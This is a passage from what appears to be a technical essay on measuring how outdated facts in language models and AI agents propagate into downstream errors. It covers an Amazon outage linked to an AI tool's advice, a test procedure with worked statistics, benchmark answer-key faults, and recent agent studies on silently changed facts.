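| AI-written code | The Financial Times first suggested that it caused several outages, by Amazon's account | None of the incidents involved it |
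| The meeting about the outages | A "deep dive" into what went wrong | A routine weekly review |
| New rules for engineers | A senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, wrote of adding "controlled friction" to the most critical changes | No new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |

The disagreements in the last two rows are partly about wording, since a routine meeting can include a deep dive and extra friction doesn't have to mean a new approval step. The disagreement in the first row is real. A deleted line in a draft could mean that Amazon hid the cause, or that somebody checked the claim and found it wrong, and the published accounts don't show which.

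It is also unclear how much damage the wiki did. Roytburg reports four high-severity incidents in one week, the worst of which locked shoppers out of checkout and account pages for six hours. Neither Amazon's statement nor the article identifies which of the four involved the wiki. The article's evidence does not fully support its headline, which says that the site crashed because of the advice.

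Both sides agree on enough to make this case useful. The tool turned an outdated value in a document into advice, the engineer acted on it, and the action affected customers. A check against a current source at any of these steps could have stopped the error. But we can't calculate the transmission, because nobody knows what the engineer would have done without the tool. Someone who read the wiki page directly might have made the same mistake, or might have noticed an old date at the top that the tool's answer left out. Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI assumes the engineer would have made the same mistake anyway.

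The harm was large because systems let a single engineer's mistake reach many customers, not because the model's reasoning compounded the error. One wrong piece of advice led to one wrong action. Limits on those systems would work just as well against a mistake an engineer made without the tool. The only available evidence of frequency is Amazon's one incident and press reports of a wider pattern, and neither includes a count of how often engineers followed the tool's advice without trouble.

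Amazon said it had addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but did not say whether that included the wiki page. If the page still holds the old information, the tool can give the next engineer the same advice.

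## How to measure the spread of a missed update

The Amazon case has no comparison run without the AI tool's advice. In a test, the tester controls what the model reads, so they can make a comparison by asking the same question again with the missing fact added.

### A procedure

1. Collect about 200 facts that really changed in the past two years. Wikidata gives start and end dates for officeholders, coaches and chief executives, so a script can do this. Record the old value, the current value and the date of the change.
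2. Ask the model directly for each fact ten times, without search, and take its most common answer, as Feng and colleagues do in TRACK. If it gives the old value, it missed the update. If it gives neither value, set the fact aside, because the model has a gap rather than an outdated fact. Also ask for the other facts that the dependent questions need, such as van Heel's birthplace.
3. Write five dependent questions per fact. Work out two answers to each in advance, one that is right now and one that would be right if the old value still held. For the birthplace of the prime minister's spouse, these are the Netherlands and London.
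4. Run each question in a fresh session under the three conditions below, several times each.
5. Label every answer as right, wrong in the way the old value predicts, wrong in some other way, or declined.

| Condition | What the model has | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Update withheld | The question and today's date | The model lacks the new fact, or would fail anyway |
| Supplied as in normal use | A search tool, a long document or a memory that contains the new fact | The model did not find the fact or did not apply it |
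| Stated outright | One sentence with the new value, just before the question | The model reasons badly, lacks another fact or clings to the old value |

The harm from not having the fact is the error rate when the update is withheld minus the error rate when it is stated outright. The harm that remains when the model could have found the fact is the error rate in normal use minus the error rate when the fact is stated outright.

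### A worked example

Suppose a model misses 20 of the 200 facts and, with the updates withheld, answers the 1,000 dependent questions as follows.

| Facts | Questions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that the model missed | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 180 that the model held | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| All 200 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

Transmission is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. With five questions per fact, each missed update causes 0.50 × 5 = 2.5 extra errors. If the model had held all 200 facts and had a 10% error rate throughout, it would have made 100 errors instead of 150, so the missed updates raise the overall error rate from 10% to 15%. This increase is the share of facts missed times transmission, 0.1 × 0.5. If the model had missed only 2% of the facts, its error rate would have risen by one percentage point.

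These estimates are uncertain despite the 1,000 questions, because the 60% comes from only 20 facts. If the 100 answers were independent, the 95% interval would extend about 10 points either side. But a model that gets one question about a fact wrong will often get the others wrong too. If the correlation between answers about the same fact is 0.5, the 100 questions carry as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 17 points either side. Adding facts narrows the interval much faster than adding questions about the same facts.

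The labels from step 5 can also change the estimate. Suppose 27 of the 90 errors on held facts match the answers that the old value predicts. In those cases the model could recite the new fact but reasoned from the old one, so they also count as missed updates. The error rate on the remaining questions about held facts is then about 7%, and missed updates account for nearly 80 of the 150 errors instead of 50.

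### Testing for compounding

The figure of 2.5 extra errors depends on the tester writing five questions per fact. With 20 questions and the same transmission, it would be 10. A tester who wants a realistic figure has to count how often people's tasks use the fact.

To test whether errors lead to further errors, an evaluator can ask the dependent questions about a fact in separate sessions and then in one shared session, where the model's earlier answers stay in its context. If transmission rises from 0.5 in separate sessions to 0.7 in the shared one, the earlier errors are making later ones more likely. If it falls, something in the shared session is helping the model use the updated fact.

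Chain length needs more care, because long chains fail more often even when the model has every fact right. Suppose each step after the changed fact has a 10% chance of error, and missing the update makes 56% of otherwise correct answers wrong.

| Steps after the changed fact | Error rate, fact held | Error rate, fact missed | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 19% | 64% | 0.45 |
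| 3 | 27% | 68% | 0.41 |

Transmission falls as the chain grows, although the missed update does the same damage to every chain that would otherwise have succeeded. The better measure here is the share of otherwise correct answers that the missed update makes wrong. If that share rises above 56% on longer chains, the error is compounding.

Evaluators can test the effect of delay by having the model answer and save its conclusions, then asking again after 10, 50 and 200 further steps. The held facts need the same delays, because models also lose accuracy in long sessions when nothing has changed.

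### What can distort the result

Because of masking, a model that missed an update can still answer correctly when the old and current values lead to the same answer. Suppose this is true of 30 of the 100 questions about missed facts. The model should get about 3 of those wrong, at the usual 10% rate. The other 57 errors then fall on the remaining 70 questions, where transmission is 0.71. Including the masked questions lowers it to 0.5. The higher figure describes how the error spreads through reasoning, and the lower one describes the harm to users. Reporting the share of masked questions lets readers convert between the two.

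A question can also be too close to the update. The answer to "Who leads the country whose capital is London?" is the changed fact itself, so the model fails when the tester withholds the update and can copy the answer when the tester states it. Scores near zero without the update and near perfect with it are a warning sign. Feng and colleagues count an update as propagating only when the model uses it as a premise, and they criticise an earlier benchmark for using updates as final answers. TRACK still has this problem to some extent.

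Multiple-choice questions can hide where an error came from. In *When Context Changes*, 82.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers to open questions were old values, compared with 29.4% when it chose from answer options, although accuracy was nearly the same. If the old answer isn't among the options, the model can't choose it, so the tester records some other mistake.

Without the 900 questions about held facts, a tester would attribute all 60 errors to missed updates, though about 10 would probably have happened anyway. This overcount is much larger for weak models on long chains. GPT-J, for example, failed about two thirds of MQuAKE's real-change questions before any edits.

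Many studies use a second model to mark the answers. If this judge marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right, the measured error rates become 14% and 59%, and transmission drops from 0.50 to 0.45. A judge whose training predates the change can do worse, by accepting "London" and rejecting "the Netherlands". Giving the judge both precomputed answers helps, and so does having a person label a sample from the missed facts and another from the held ones. Models can also help check the questions. When Feng and colleagues had two models review TRACK, the models judged that only 88.0% of the supporting facts were needed to answer their questions. Missing an unnecessary fact would do no harm, so including such facts would lower the measured transmission.

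Finally, missed facts are unlikely to be typical. A model is more likely to miss a change that few people wrote about, and it probably also knows less about the people and places involved. In that case, the 10% baseline from held facts is too low. The runs that state the update outright correct for this. If the model still gets 15 of the 100 questions wrong when given the fact, the missing fact accounts for 45 errors, and transmission is 0.45 instead of 0.50.

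A tester could find more missed facts by choosing only changes that came after the model's cutoff. This would give a better estimate of how much missed facts add to downstream errors, but it wouldn't show how often the model misses updates, so the tester would need a separate random sample to estimate the overall rise in error.

### Errors in the answer key

MQuAKE, the source of many of the editing results above, contains a large number of faulty questions. In *MQuAKE-Remastered*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), a separate team from the one that built MQuAKE, audited the 3,000-question subset that most later studies use.

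| Fault | Example | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| An edit for one question changes the answer to another that was supposed to stay as it was | One edit makes Kamal Haasan a US citizen, and another question needs his real citizenship | 2,013, with edits for 100 questions in force |
| Edits for two questions interfere | An edit for one question changes a step that another edited question takes to be unchanged | 998, with all edits in force |
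| The wording leaves out a step | "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?" should ask about his employer | 672 |
| Two edits contradict each other | Nintendo or Fiat makes the Ford Mustang | 3 |
| Duplicates | | 4 |

Whether these faults matter depends on how a study uses the questions. MQuAKE's original protocol scores only questions with edits, which avoids a fault that affects 2,013 questions. Testing questions one at a time prevents them from interfering with each other. When all the edits are in force, interference affects only one of the 1,868 questions based on real changes, so it can't explain why MEND's score fell to 4.6% in that setting. The missing steps are a problem in every setting and affect 233 of the real-change questions.

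Repairing the data helped a strong method far more than a weak one. With the edits for 1,000 questions applied, MeLLo with Vicuna-7B scored 14.4% on the original subset and 14.6% on the repaired one. The auditors' own method, GWalk, rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. This makes sense because a faulty answer key penalises only answers that would otherwise be right, and a weak method has few of those. *DeepEdit* (2024) had already found and removed the 998 interfering questions. Zhong and colleagues, who built MQuAKE, confirmed the audit's findings and revised the subset, but the revision still has the missing steps and duplicates. Testers who use real changes avoid most of the interference, because facts that all hold on one date can't contradict each other.

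Answer keys can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined questions whose answers can change in five popular tests of factual knowledge, and compared the keys with information on the web in July 2025. The keys differed from the web on 24% of these questions in Natural Questions, 28% in SelfAware, 37% in both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and 64% in BoolQ. For example, the key for SelfAware, released in 2023, still lists China as the most populous country. Eight models were marked wrong for giving the current answer on 8% to 24% of these questions, depending on the model and the test.

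The drift figures are rough. Software looked up the current answers, and human reviewers judged about 90% of a sample correct. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so random answers would disagree with its key only half the time, and changing facts alone are unlikely to explain 64% disagreement. Outdated answer keys are still a serious problem for anyone measuring missed updates. Under a 2023 key, Hubli is right and the Netherlands is wrong, so a model could score higher by missing the update, and the measured transmission could be negative.

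Outdated answer keys distort results more when the prompt also contains old text. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the old key when the passages were left out, but agreed with the old key 12.2 points more often when they were included. Dating each question, as TRACK does, and recomputing the key on the day of the test would prevent most of these problems.

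### The missing experiment

To test directly whether errors compound in long tasks, researchers need to change a fact partway through an agent's task without notice, run an identical copy of the task in which the fact stays the same, and count the errors that follow. Several studies from late 2026 come close, but none does all three.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, had an agent repeat the same task in six sessions in a row, using simulated apps for payments, messages and music. In one version, software silently altered a record after the third session, for example by reassigning a phone number to someone else, while in the other nothing changed. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B and could retrieve notes from earlier sessions. The table gives its success rate on 700 tasks.

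| | Sessions 1–3 | Sessions 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Record changes | 78.4% | 18.4% |
| Nothing changes | 78.6% | 83.4% |

The agent with notes scored 60.0 points lower in the changed version. It improved by 4.8 points when nothing changed, because its notes helped, so the change lowered its score by 64.8 points. By the same calculation, an agent without memory lost only 2.8 points, so the altered tasks were hardly more difficult. After the change, the agent with notes did far worse than the one without. When its notes contained the old answer to a question, it repeated that answer every time. On tasks that required an action, it acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 sessions after the change, for instance by paying an outdated recipient.

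Ren and Zhang also recomputed the right answers after each change, since the original scoring would have marked agents that adapted as wrong. However, every session repeats the same task and starts from a clean copy of the apps. A wrong payment in session 4 can't affect session 5, so the design can't show errors compounding across sessions.

In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed information during a task but told the agent about the change. Fifteen open-weight models did 24 tasks twice, once with the final information from the start and once with an earlier version followed by an explicit correction. Of the 129 model-task pairs that succeeded with the final information from the start, 52 failed with the correction, while 20 of the 231 that failed at first succeeded with the correction, a net loss of about 9 percentage points. Each model did each task only once per condition,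 so some of the changes in both directions are probably chance. The correction usually arrived before the agent had acted on the old information, so errors had little time to spread.

In Wang, Lai and colleagues' *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a hidden rule changes during the task without announcement. Removing the change raised the average score of eight models by 6.2 points, on a scale where random choices score 0 and the best choices score 100. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points and GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing. These agents received a score after each batch of decisions, which could alert them to the change. The rules were also invented, so training had not biased the models towards the old one.

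*LongBusBench* (2026) offers a useful measure of delay, the time an agent takes to abandon an outdated plan. The agent controls simulated buses while operating conditions change for four hours and then change back. One agent took 2.47 hours and another took 3.75 hours.

The missing experiment could combine these designs:

1. Give an agent a task of about 100 steps, such as arranging an embassy's events for a season, in which 20 later outputs depend on one fact and 20 do not.
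2. Save everything at step 40, including the context, memory, files and databases, and continue from identical copies.
3. Leave one copy unchanged. In another, change the fact silently but let the agent find the new value if it looks. In a third, announce the change. In a fourth, silently change an unrelated record.
4. Run each copy at least ten times to separate the effect from chance, and let the agent's mistakes stand.
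5. Score each later output against an answer worked out in advance.

Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, shows why step 4 matters. The study gave models four successive updates to procurement, scheduling and resource plans and kept each method's earlier mistakes in the plan, as they would be in real use. When models recomputed everything from the full current facts, GPT-6 Luna got the whole plan right 99.4% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 100%. When they worked from a short running summary instead, Luna fell to 61.1% and Sol stayed at 99.6%. Models this accurate with the full facts should make few errors in the copy that announces the change, at least on tasks with explicit rules.

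Scoring must also separate outputs that the change makes wrong from those that merely depend on the fact. This distinction underlies the three sets of conclusions in the supply-chain testbed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases with such labels in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*. In one, a user's Friday flight makes a planned 3 p.m. review impossible, though the update does not mention the review. Their memory system beat a version of CUPMEM at identifying affected conclusions by 6.9 points one step from the change and 26.0 points at three or more steps. With only 50 cases, these margins are uncertain, but they suggest that a test should follow the consequences for several steps.

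The tester can plot the difference in error rate between the silently changed copy and the unchanged one at each step after the change. Suppose the difference is 30 points after ten steps. If it falls to 7.5 points after thirty, it is halving every ten steps, and the repair rate c is about 7% per step. If it is still 30 points, the error persists without growing, and if it has reached 45, the error is compounding. The difference between the copy with the unrelated change and the unchanged copy should stay near zero. If it doesn't, the agent is reacting to any disturbance, and the tester can't attribute the errors to the outdated fact alone.
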